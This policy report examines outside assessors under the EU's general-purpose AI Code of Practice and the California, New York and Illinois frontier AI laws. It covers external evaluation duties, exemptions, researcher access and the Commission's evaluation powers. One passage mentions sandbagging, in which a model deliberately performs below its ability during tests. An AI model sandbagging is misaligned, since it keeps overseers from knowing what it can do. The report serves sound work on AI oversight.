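# Outside assessors in the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice and in US state frontier AI laws

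## What the laws ask developers to assess, and where outsiders come in

Frontier AI laws govern the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have such rules. Each set of rules requires the developer to assess whether its own model could contribute to very large-scale harm, act to reduce that risk, and record its methods in a document that most of the rules call a framework. The rules differ much more in how they treat outside assessors, meaning anyone who examines the model, the risk assessment or the developer's compliance without being under the developer's control. Some give these assessors a definite role, while others barely mention them.

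The EU rules concern *systemic risk*, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and to effects that can spread at scale through the EU market. The state laws use the term *catastrophic risk*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a loss of control.

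The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is binding. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which contains the Safety and Security chapter, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A company that signs the chapter is a *signatory*. According to CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a signatory that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must comply with the Act by other means.

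| Rule | Date | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary route to compliance with the binding AI Act | 2 August 2025 (the Act's duties); 2 August 2026 (enforcement) |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding statute | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | Binding statute | 1 January 2027 |
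| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Binding statute | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

In December 2026, only the EU rules and SB 53 apply to anyone. SB 53 has applied since the start of the year, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The EU duties are older, but the Commission could not demand information, examine models or order recalls until August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law before the act took effect. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces the change to an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul. Illinois's law takes effect in two stages,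 with the audit duty in the second, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California also adopted SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026, which deal with assessors rather than with what developers must assess.

### The four steps of a risk assessment

The EU Code sets out risk assessment in more detail than any of the state laws does. The four steps relevant here are testing the model, modelling how harm could happen, estimating how likely and how severe it would be, and deciding whether to proceed.

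Suppose that a developer has trained a new model and worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. It might start by giving two groups of people with little training in biology the same planning task, letting one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and comparing the results. This is a human uplift study. The Code lists it among several testing methods, including benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If the group with the model does much better, the developer has learned something about the model but very little about the chance of an attack.

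The developer also needs an account of how the AI system could lead to harm, which the Code calls systemic risk modelling. This involves working out who would try to cause the harm, how many of them would get past the AI system's refusals and filters, what they would need besides advice, and at which points better advice would make a difference. The modelling must build on scenarios that the developer has already written down.

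The developer can estimate the risk only after that. Suppose it believes that 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for an attack, and that its safeguards would stop 90% of them, leaving two. Suppose the model's help also raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a gain of 0.0009. The added probability of a successful attack is 2 × 0.0009 = 0.0018 a year, or about 1 in 560. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, the expected toll is 1.8 additional deaths a year.

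If the safeguards instead stop only half of the 20 people, ten get through and the probability rises to 0.009, about 1 in 110. The risk is five times as large, even though the uplift study has not changed. The study bears on only one number in the calculation, and only loosely, since planning a task is not the same as carrying it out. The other numbers came from the developer's judgement about attackers and its own defences.

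Real estimates may look different. The Code accepts a probability distribution or a range of percentages, but it also accepts a single word such as "moderate", or a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact. A verbal estimate rests on the same assumptions about attackers and safeguards, but it is harder for a reader to see which of them affect the estimate most.

The last step is to decide whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. Under the Code, signatories describe in advance how they will decide, add a safety margin for possible errors, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. Developers choose the level themselves, as CSET points out, though setting it in advance makes it harder to change when a release date is near. The Code also requires signatories to define their risk tiers by what a model can do, but including risk estimates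 in those tiers is optional. Test results may therefore well influence the decision more than the developer's risk estimate, though the developer must still take that estimate into account.

The state laws require less in the middle of this sequence. SB 53 requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to describe their capability thresholds, their mitigations and their review before deploying a model. It does not list a separate estimate of probability and severity.

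### Three jobs for an outsider

An outsider could check any of these points, but would need different things for each. Repeating the uplift study requires participants and access to the model, preferably a version with few safeguards. Checking the path to harm requires knowledge of how weapons programmes succeed and fail, and access to the developer's scenarios. The 90% figure for the safeguards probably rests on internal records, so an outsider would need those to check it. Examining the decision to proceed requires the criteria the company set in advance and an account of how it applied them.

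An *external evaluator* tests the model itself. In the example, an evaluator might run a better uplift study, or attack the safeguards and find that they fail half the time. That failure rate would greatly change the estimate, but only if someone included it in the calculation.

A *compliance auditor* checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires. Illinois has created this role by requiring developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Such an auditor would check whether the company ran the uplift study before release, as it had promised in its framework, and whether the right people signed off on the result. A company could do all of this and pass the audit, yet still believe a risk was 1 in 560 when the better figure was 1 in 110.

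A *risk reviewer* judges the developer's reasoning. The reviewer asks, for example, why the figure is 20 attackers and not 200, whether the 90% comes from tests against determined experts or from ordinary traffic, and whether the developer has left out a route that needs no laboratory skill. A reviewer might never use the model, and might disagree with a developer even when its tests and paperwork are in order.

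One organisation can do more than one of these jobs, and statutory language often fails to separate them. SB 53 refers to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", which could mean an evaluator running tests or a reviewer reading an argument. The Code has a similar ambiguity. Besides its provisions on external testing, it provides for "external assurance" to a company's board, "as appropriate", about whether the company's risk processes are adequate. Either an auditor or a reviewer might provide this assurance.

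### How the question arose

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required annual audits by independent third parties and the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have set penalties tied to the cost of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the legal publication Lawfare, he shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but thought the bill was too sweeping and out of step with the pace of the technology. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice.

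*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. But it said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which means relying on developers' expertise while having someone else confirm their claims.

Bommasani and colleagues drew part of their case from two industries where, in their view, third-party assessment could have given policymakers the companies' internal evidence earlier. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The energy industry is the closer parallel to an AI developer's risk estimate, because its companies held forecasts. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly treated such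 projections as speculative.

The report also argues that AI models are new and complicated, and spread so quickly that developers cannot fully understand the risks on their own. Even a developer that hides nothing can disclose only what it knows. Outsiders can help because there are thousands of them, their different backgrounds lead them to notice different things, and they have no commercial ties to the company. The report distinguishes these third parties from developers testing their own models (first parties) and contractors working for them (second parties). Whatever a statute calls it, an auditor that the developer hires and pays is closer to a second party by this standard.

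These two arguments call for different outsiders. An auditor or risk reviewer with a right to see internal records can address the worry that a company knows more than it admits, while the worry that it doesn't know enough calls for a large number of people testing the model. The report's most concrete proposal would help with the second problem by giving good-faith testers a *safe harbor*, a legal protection like the one that security researchers have. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The report took up the idea from an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed in March 2024. A safe harbor would let a biologist probe a released model without fear of a lawsuit, but she still couldn't see why the developer thinks its safeguards stop 90% of attackers.

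The report also acknowledges that the science of evaluating AI is immature, which limits outsiders as much as developers, since an independent tester using a poor test will get poor results. Opening a company's internal work to outsiders also has drawbacks, including the exposure of trade secrets and of information that bears on national security. The report treats these as problems to address in designing an assessment regime, not as reasons to do without one.

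SB 53 followed three months later. In its findings, the legislature praised the working group's principles and copied several of them nearly word for word. The report's sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The matching finding in the statute omits third-party evaluations but keeps the other two. This omission shouldn't be given too much weight, since it is in a preamble and the operative text still mentions third parties, but it fits a law that has developers describe their use of outsiders.

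Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, quoted the California Report to criticise SB 53, and argued that without a robust third-party requirement the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The worry is reasonable, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general has to find out that a statement is false before acting on it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the California Report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. In its account, government bodies do the verifying, and SB 53 is a first step that produces evidence for later policy. It still concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

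### Three questions for each law

A phrase like "third-party assessment" can therefore cover very different arrangements, and three questions help to tell them apart.

A law may require an outside assessment, or it may only require the developer to describe whatever outside assessment it chooses to arrange. In the second case, a developer can comply by honestly reporting that it did very little.

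The developer or a public authority could select the assessor, or assessors could in effect select themselves if the law protects anyone who decides to test a model. The Code defines an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. An assessor can meet that definition even if the signatory chose it.

What the assessor judges is the easiest of the three questions to overlook. It could be the model, the developer's compliance, or the reasoning behind the risk estimate. A reader who learns that outsiders examined a model before its release may take that as a verdict on its safety. Bommasani and colleagues warned of this, and wanted developers to disclose how much time and access the outsiders had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to publish.

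## The EU Code: outside testing before a model is released

Of the rules in force in December 2026, only the EU Code requires developers to have outsiders test a model before releasing it. The requirement is in an appendix to the Safety and Security chapter. It has two exemptions and applies only to companies that chose to sign the Code.

### What signing commits a company to

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that could stem from them. In the Act, a provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market. The article does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, mentions both internal and independent external testing.

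The Code is more specific. Its measures are worded "Signatories will", and a company that signs commits to them. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

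A signatory that skipped outside testing without a valid excuse would break its commitment, but that alone would not break the Act. It would probably have to convince the AI Office in some other way that its testing met Article 55. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

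Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, according to the Commission's list, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", TechInformed reported. The outside-testing duty is in that chapter, so it applies to xAI as well.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list. Article 55 still applies to these companies if they offer sufficiently advanced models in the EU, but it does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

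Many of the companies that did sign probably have no model covered by the chapter. The experts who drafted it assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

### The default duty

Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations in addition to the company's own tests.

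The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company may have to add others that it identifies itself. Having outside biologists test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons does not meet the duty on cyberattacks, but one organisation could cover several risks if it had the expertise for each.

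The duty to use external evaluators is part of what the Code calls the full risk assessment. A company must carry one out before it places a model on the market, and again if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Its most capable models also generally need a new assessment every six months, though the company can reuse earlier work that is still sound. Between full assessments, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which do not require external evaluators. It could therefore use a new model internally for some time before an external evaluator sees it.

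External tests must meet the same standards as internal ones. The results should be reproducible and informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Evaluators must also draw out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Appendix 3.3 also requires evaluations to examine the safeguards, and to do so more thoroughly the more the company relies on them in deciding whether to accept the risk. In the biological example, the estimated risk was five times as high if the safeguards stopped half of the attackers rather than 90%. The decision there depends heavily on the safeguards, so testers must try hard to break them. The Code does not say whether those testers must come from outside the company.

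The appendix also sets no minimum for the number of outside evaluators or their share of the testing. A company that ran fifty biological tests itself and hired an outsider to run one could therefore argue that it had complied. The AI Office could reasonably reply that the Code's recitals require a reading that serves its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

### When a model resembles an earlier one

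A company does not need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Appendix 2 explains how a model qualifies.

The company first chooses a *safe reference model*. This can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or a later one that has gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well. The Code assumes this if the company built the model itself; for someone else's model, the company would need the parameters and everything else that a full assessment requires. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

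The company must then compare the new model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, though the company may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous. If its information is incomplete or its measurements are noisy, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

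A developer might release a large model in March after outside testing, then a smaller and cheaper version in June. The smaller model scores lower on everything and has the same safeguards. Having the same biologists test it would take up their time for little benefit, and the exemption lets the developer skip that testing.

A reference model from before July 2025 may never have been tested by outside evaluators. The drafters' statement gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at that time. Each of those companies can compare a new model with its own older one and, if the new model is no more dangerous, release it without external evaluators. This exemption makes little difference to the newest flagship models, which are far more capable, but it could cover many of the smaller ones.

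The Code also leaves unclear whether a model that was exempt from outside testing in this way can serve as the reference model for the next one. A reference model must have completed the "full" assessment, but elsewhere the Code describes similar models as exempt from parts of it. If an exempt model can serve as the reference, several small gains in ability, each negligible compared with the previous model, could add up to a large gain that no outsider has examined.

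The company makes all these judgements itself and has to justify them in its Model Report. The AI Office can dispute them, but usually only once the model is on the market. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### When a company finds no evaluator

The other exemption covers a company that tries and fails to appoint qualified evaluators. The company must have started looking early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

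A company that uses this exemption must take account of "the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much uncertainty to add, so the company decides. In the biological example, a developer with no outside testers might concede that its safeguards could be stopping 75% of attackers rather than 90%. Five people a year would then get through instead of two, and the added probability of an attack would rise from about 1 in 560 to about 1 in 220. Or the developer might decide that its own red team was so good that its estimate should barely change.

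If the company uses either exemption, it must also justify doing so in the Model Report. For a failed search, that presumably means showing the AI Office when and where the company looked and why nobody suitable took the job.

### Who counts as independent and qualified

The Code's definition of "independent external" rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be "free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions", with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. Either a single expert or an organisation can meet this definition. The definition does not mention fees, so it is debatable whether a paid evaluator is financially dependent.

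The criteria for evaluators' qualifications, in Appendix 3.5, are separate from those for independence. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk itself, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must agree to protect commercially confidential information before they see it.

That last criterion gives the company some leverage, because an evaluator that refuses the company's confidentiality terms may not count as qualified. The company could then say it could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives evaluators control over the publication of their findings, so a ban on publishing anything would be hard to defend, but it leaves the two sides to work out what must stay confidential.

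Appendix 3.4 gives only indicative qualifications for the teams that run evaluations, such as a doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised test for the risk, or three years of work in a relevant field.

### What evaluators get to work with

External evaluators are entitled to "adequate" access, information, time and other resources, on the terms that Appendix 3.4 sets for a company's own testers.

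Access can go well beyond prompting the finished product. Where appropriate, it includes the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and its logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next words). It may also include activations and gradients, measurements from inside the model that help specialists see how it arrives at an output. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), written while the Code was being drafted, argued that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks, and examined how to give them access to those internals securely.

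For the biological example, the most useful item is probably the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that hardly ever refuses. An uplift study on the ordinary version may mostly measure how often the model refuses, while a study on the helpful-only version can measure how much a person could learn after getting past the refusals.

The developer should also give evaluators the model's specifications, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a conversation begins), and relevant training data, test sets and earlier results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days for evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that first runs a public call of the same length has to start about eight weeks before its planned release to avoid a delay. The developer must also provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs,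 and engineers who can spot software bugs that make the model look less capable than it is.

Words like "adequate" and "as appropriate" give the company some discretion, though less than they would in ordinary speech. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so a company can't justify limited access by convenience alone, but it can cite security. The Code calls for companies to weigh the dangers of deeper access and protect against them. Companies may run background checks on people who could reach the parameters of an unreleased model.

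The company also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' tests without express permission. Otherwise, it could collect the questions and train the next version of its model to pass.

### The company's choice and what it must report

The company picks the evaluator. Appendix 3.5 gives the AI Office no say in the appointment, and no public body assigns evaluators to models. Under Measure 7.4, the company must afterwards explain in the Model Report how its choice meets the qualification criteria. This explanation would reveal an evaluator with no background in biology, but it would be less useful against a company that chose the most lenient of several qualified candidates.

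The Model Report must also include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and including one does not mean that the company endorses it. The Code does not require evaluators to write a report, so there may be none to include. But under Measure 7.3, the company must either describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. The company chooses which, although a direct account would be more valuable because evaluators have good reason to mention a test they had no time to run.

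The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first. The interim report must describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision, but it doesn't have to include the evaluators' own reports. The AI Office may therefore read the company's account of the outside testing up to three weeks before it reads the evaluators' reports, while the model is already in use.

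Companies need to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the Code does not require the summary to name the evaluators.

### Do the evaluators judge the risk estimate?

On the most natural reading of the Code, external evaluators do not estimate risk. The Code treats model evaluation (Measure 3.2), risk modelling (3.3) and risk estimation (3.4) as separate steps. Appendix 3 specifies the evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires, so the external evaluators it describes work on that step. The company makes the risk estimates under Measure 3.4, which states that "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm" and does not mention outsiders.

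The list of information that companies must give evaluators fits this reading. It covers specifications, data and test results, but not the company's risk model or risk estimate. The list is a minimum, and evaluators arguably need to see the company's risk scenarios too, since they have to match the skill of the attackers in those scenarios. Still, it would be strange to expect outsiders to review an estimate that the Code doesn't entitle them to read.

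Model evaluation can inform the estimate of a risk, but it does not include making that estimate. If it did, Measure 3.4, which covers estimation, would be redundant. The best argument for a wider role for external evaluators is that the glossary calls model evaluation a "technique that can be used in all stages of systemic risk assessment", from identifying a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable. On this view, an external evaluator could take part at every stage, including estimation. But a technique can be used at a stage without making up the whole stage.

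The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), an invitation to a workshop on evaluators, slightly supports the wider view. It refers to outside organisations that companies engage "to evaluate GPAI models and assess their systemic risks" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). This suggests that AI Office staff may see evaluators as doing more than running tests, but an event notice can't add a duty to the Code.

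Measure 3.4 connects the two jobs in one respect, by requiring the company's estimate to take into account the information from its risk analysis, including the results of external tests. If outside testers defeat the safeguards half the time, the company cannot keep its 90% figure without considering that result. It could still argue that real attackers are less skilled than the testers, or that its monitoring would catch most of those who got through. Either argument might be right, but the company does not need any outsider to agree with it.

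The measure also requires "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods. If independent review of estimates became part of the state of the art, a company might have to adopt it. It has no such duty now, and it could easily argue that the state of the art does not yet include independent review.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to report whether and how evaluators' "input" informed its decision to proceed. "Input" is broad enough to include an opinion on the estimate, and so is the "report" in Measure 7.4. An evaluator who thought the company had counted far too few attackers could therefore say so, and that opinion could reach the AI Office, but neither measure requires anyone to ask for it.

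Measure 8.1, which provides for external assurance to a company's board, comes closest to risk review, though it does not concern external evaluators. An assurance provider could tell the board that the company's method for counting attackers is poor, which would be serious outside scrutiny.

It is also easy to avoid, because the Code assigns work to external assurance providers only "if available" and presumes that a company has fulfilled the measure if it has, among other things, an internal audit function and whatever outside support is appropriate. An assurance provider examines processes, so it could approve the method without looking at the estimate for a particular model. Its findings go to the board, while those of the external evaluators go into the Model Report. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission's legal analysis of these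 provisions, identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of its commitment that most needs clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it.

An external evaluator can therefore change the numbers that go into a company's risk estimate, but the Code does not require anyone outside the company to check how it uses them. The AI Office can check this because the Model Report must include the estimate and a justification for it.

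### How the clause changed in drafting

The first draft, from November 2024, gave little detail. It called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder, and named the AI Office and suitable third parties as possible testers. Under that wording, a company might have met its duty by letting the AI Office do the testing. The final appendix requires independent external evaluators and does not mention the AI Office as one.

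The next two drafts added detail, which drew opposition. Two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register give one large developer's view of the drafts. The register's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), identifies the filer as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent the papers to the German economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

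The second draft of the Code expected companies to give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering help and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access to models. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected that this went far beyond the existing practice of letting in a few chosen assessors under strict conditions. The company wanted the Code to recognise looser arrangements after release, such as outside research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

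The third draft, in March 2025, set out the duty to obtain outside assessment in two measures, II.11.1 for before release and II.11.2 for after it. Measure II.4.11 separately covered evaluators' access and qualifications. Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional in both periods. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a comment from the Centre for European Policy, Küsters found the role of external evaluations still unclear and warned that the influence of large US companies could reduce the Code to a document that legitimises what they already do.

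Microsoft argued that the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not prescribe a method, and that Recital 114 explicitly lets them choose between internal and external testing. In its view, a code for showing compliance with the Act should not demand more than the Act does. It also argued on practical grounds that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders can assess systemic risks, and that nobody has settled how to tell whether an external test is valid. It said that mandating external testing would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit.

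interface, a European think tank on technology policy, drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage of assessors. It proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for companies that find nobody qualified in a four-week search. New evaluation organisations would then know that there was a market to enter. This is a good answer to the shortage, because optional testing gives nobody much reason to build the capacity whose absence is the argument against a mandate. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, welcomed the requirement for other reasons. Outsiders bring a broader range of expertise, it argued, and people are more likely to trust that their results are objective.

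The final text keeps the mandate but accommodates some of Microsoft's concerns. Microsoft had suggested that the Code encourage outside assessment before release only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. The two exemptions resemble the first and last of these conditions. The final text omits the condition about expertise, so a company with expert internal testers still needs outside assessors unless an exemption applies. The failed-search exemption looks much like interface's proposal, since 20 business days is four weeks. The final text also replaces the second draft's "non-restrictive" access with "adequate" access.

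The duty's wording may also have narrowed. Microsoft described the third draft's measures as dealing with external "assessment", and interface also wrote of third-party "assessments", but the final appendix requires external "model evaluations". In the Code, risk assessment includes estimating the risk and deciding whether to accept it, while evaluation is one technique within that process. Microsoft used the terms loosely, so this is weak evidence of what the drafters intended, but the final wording makes it harder to argue that outsiders must review the risk estimate.

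Microsoft signed the Code despite its legal objection. That objection was weaker against a voluntary code than it would have been against a statute, because a company that thinks internal testing is enough can decline to sign and make that case to the AI Office.

A non-signatory's freedom has been less certain since October 2026, when the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* traced the involvement of external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b) of the Act itself. That paragraph requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention outsiders. If the AI Office keeps this reading, it may expect Meta to use external evaluators too, and the dispute over Recital 114 could return in an enforcement case.

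The same document describes work on the gap in standards that Microsoft had complained about. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The experts praised the proposal but also raised questions and concerns. The system could grow into the full accreditation scheme that interface had asked for. For now a company still chooses its own evaluator, but it may have to defend choosing one with a low score. The AI Office calls the report its current view, which may change as the field develops.

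## The EU after release: researcher access and the AI Office's own evaluations

Once a model is on the EU market, the Code also commits signatories to open it to outside researchers whom the company approves. The AI Act lets the European Commission examine the model or appoint experts to do so without the company's approval.

### Access for outside researchers

Researchers' access comes from Measure 3.5 of the Code (not Appendix 3.5, which covers testing before release). Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, in which a company watches a released model for signs that its risk is no longer acceptable. To help with this monitoring, the measure commits companies to giving "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to the model. The Future of Life Institute takes "free" to mean without charge.

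For each systemic risk, these evaluators get the most capable model version on the market, its chains of thought if it has any, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. A model that is about as safe as a reference model, or safer, is exempt, as it is before release, but the measure makes no exception for a company that fails to find evaluators.

In the biological example, a researcher who attacks the released version might find that its safeguards stop half of the attackers rather than 90%. With the other version, she could measure how much the model helps someone who has got past the safeguards. She still couldn't check the developer's assumption that 20 people a year would try, because the measure gives her access to models, not the company's documents.

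Companies can provide access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the model's parameters. They may give fewer people access to the version with the fewest safeguards and set stricter criteria and security for it. This is reasonable, since that version would be the most useful to an attacker.

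Researchers can apply for access, and a company must publish its criteria for assessing applications. But the company writes the criteria and decides who meets them, and the measure gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. The measure also doesn't define an "adequate number", or specify how soon after release access must begin or how long it must last.

The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it needs their express permission to train a model on the tests. The rule before release is stricter, as the company then needs permission even to store or analyse the tests. But monitoring after release would achieve little if the company couldn't act on the findings. A bad enough result could require a new assessment and an updated Model Report.

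### Protection for researchers who publish

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing a researcher's account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly permitted it.
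- They do not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as legally feasible.
- They do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
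- They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The Code limits the procedure in the last condition, which would otherwise give the company a great deal of control. The company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible only if "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. That exception could apply quite often to biological risks, since a working method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous until the company fixes the problem. The measure does not specify who settles disputes over whether a longer delay is justified.

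The promise resembles the safe harbor that the California Report proposed but is weaker. It protects "independent external evaluators", so a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary subscription, without applying to the company, can't be sure it covers her. The code is also voluntary, and the measure gives researchers no way to enforce the promise.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

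The Commission's own powers come from the AI Act, so they also apply to companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 92* gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model, in both cases after consulting the AI Board.

One ground for an evaluation is to check whether a company is complying with the Act. The AI Office can use this ground only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, that article lets the Commission request documents and information from a company. The AI Office must therefore request information before it tests a model on this ground.

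The other ground for an evaluation is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, which suggests that the AI Office can also act without an alert. This ground is broader because it requires neither a suspected breach nor a failed attempt to get the information in writing.

The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, set a deadline, and specify the fines for failing to provide access. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

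The Commission set out how this works in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026 and in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings*. Under the regulation, the Commission can request the model's weights (its parameters), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to change the system's state while interacting with it. This access may match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

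These terms are much stronger than the Code's, which let a company decide what access is adequate and defend its choice later. Here the Commission specifies the access in a binding decision, and the company must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

### How the Commission chooses experts

AI Office staff can carry out evaluations themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can select experts from a standing list drawn up through a public call for expressions of interest, hire them under the EU's ordinary procurement rules, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

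When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Each expert must make a declaration of interest, remain independent throughout the appointment and protect confidential information.

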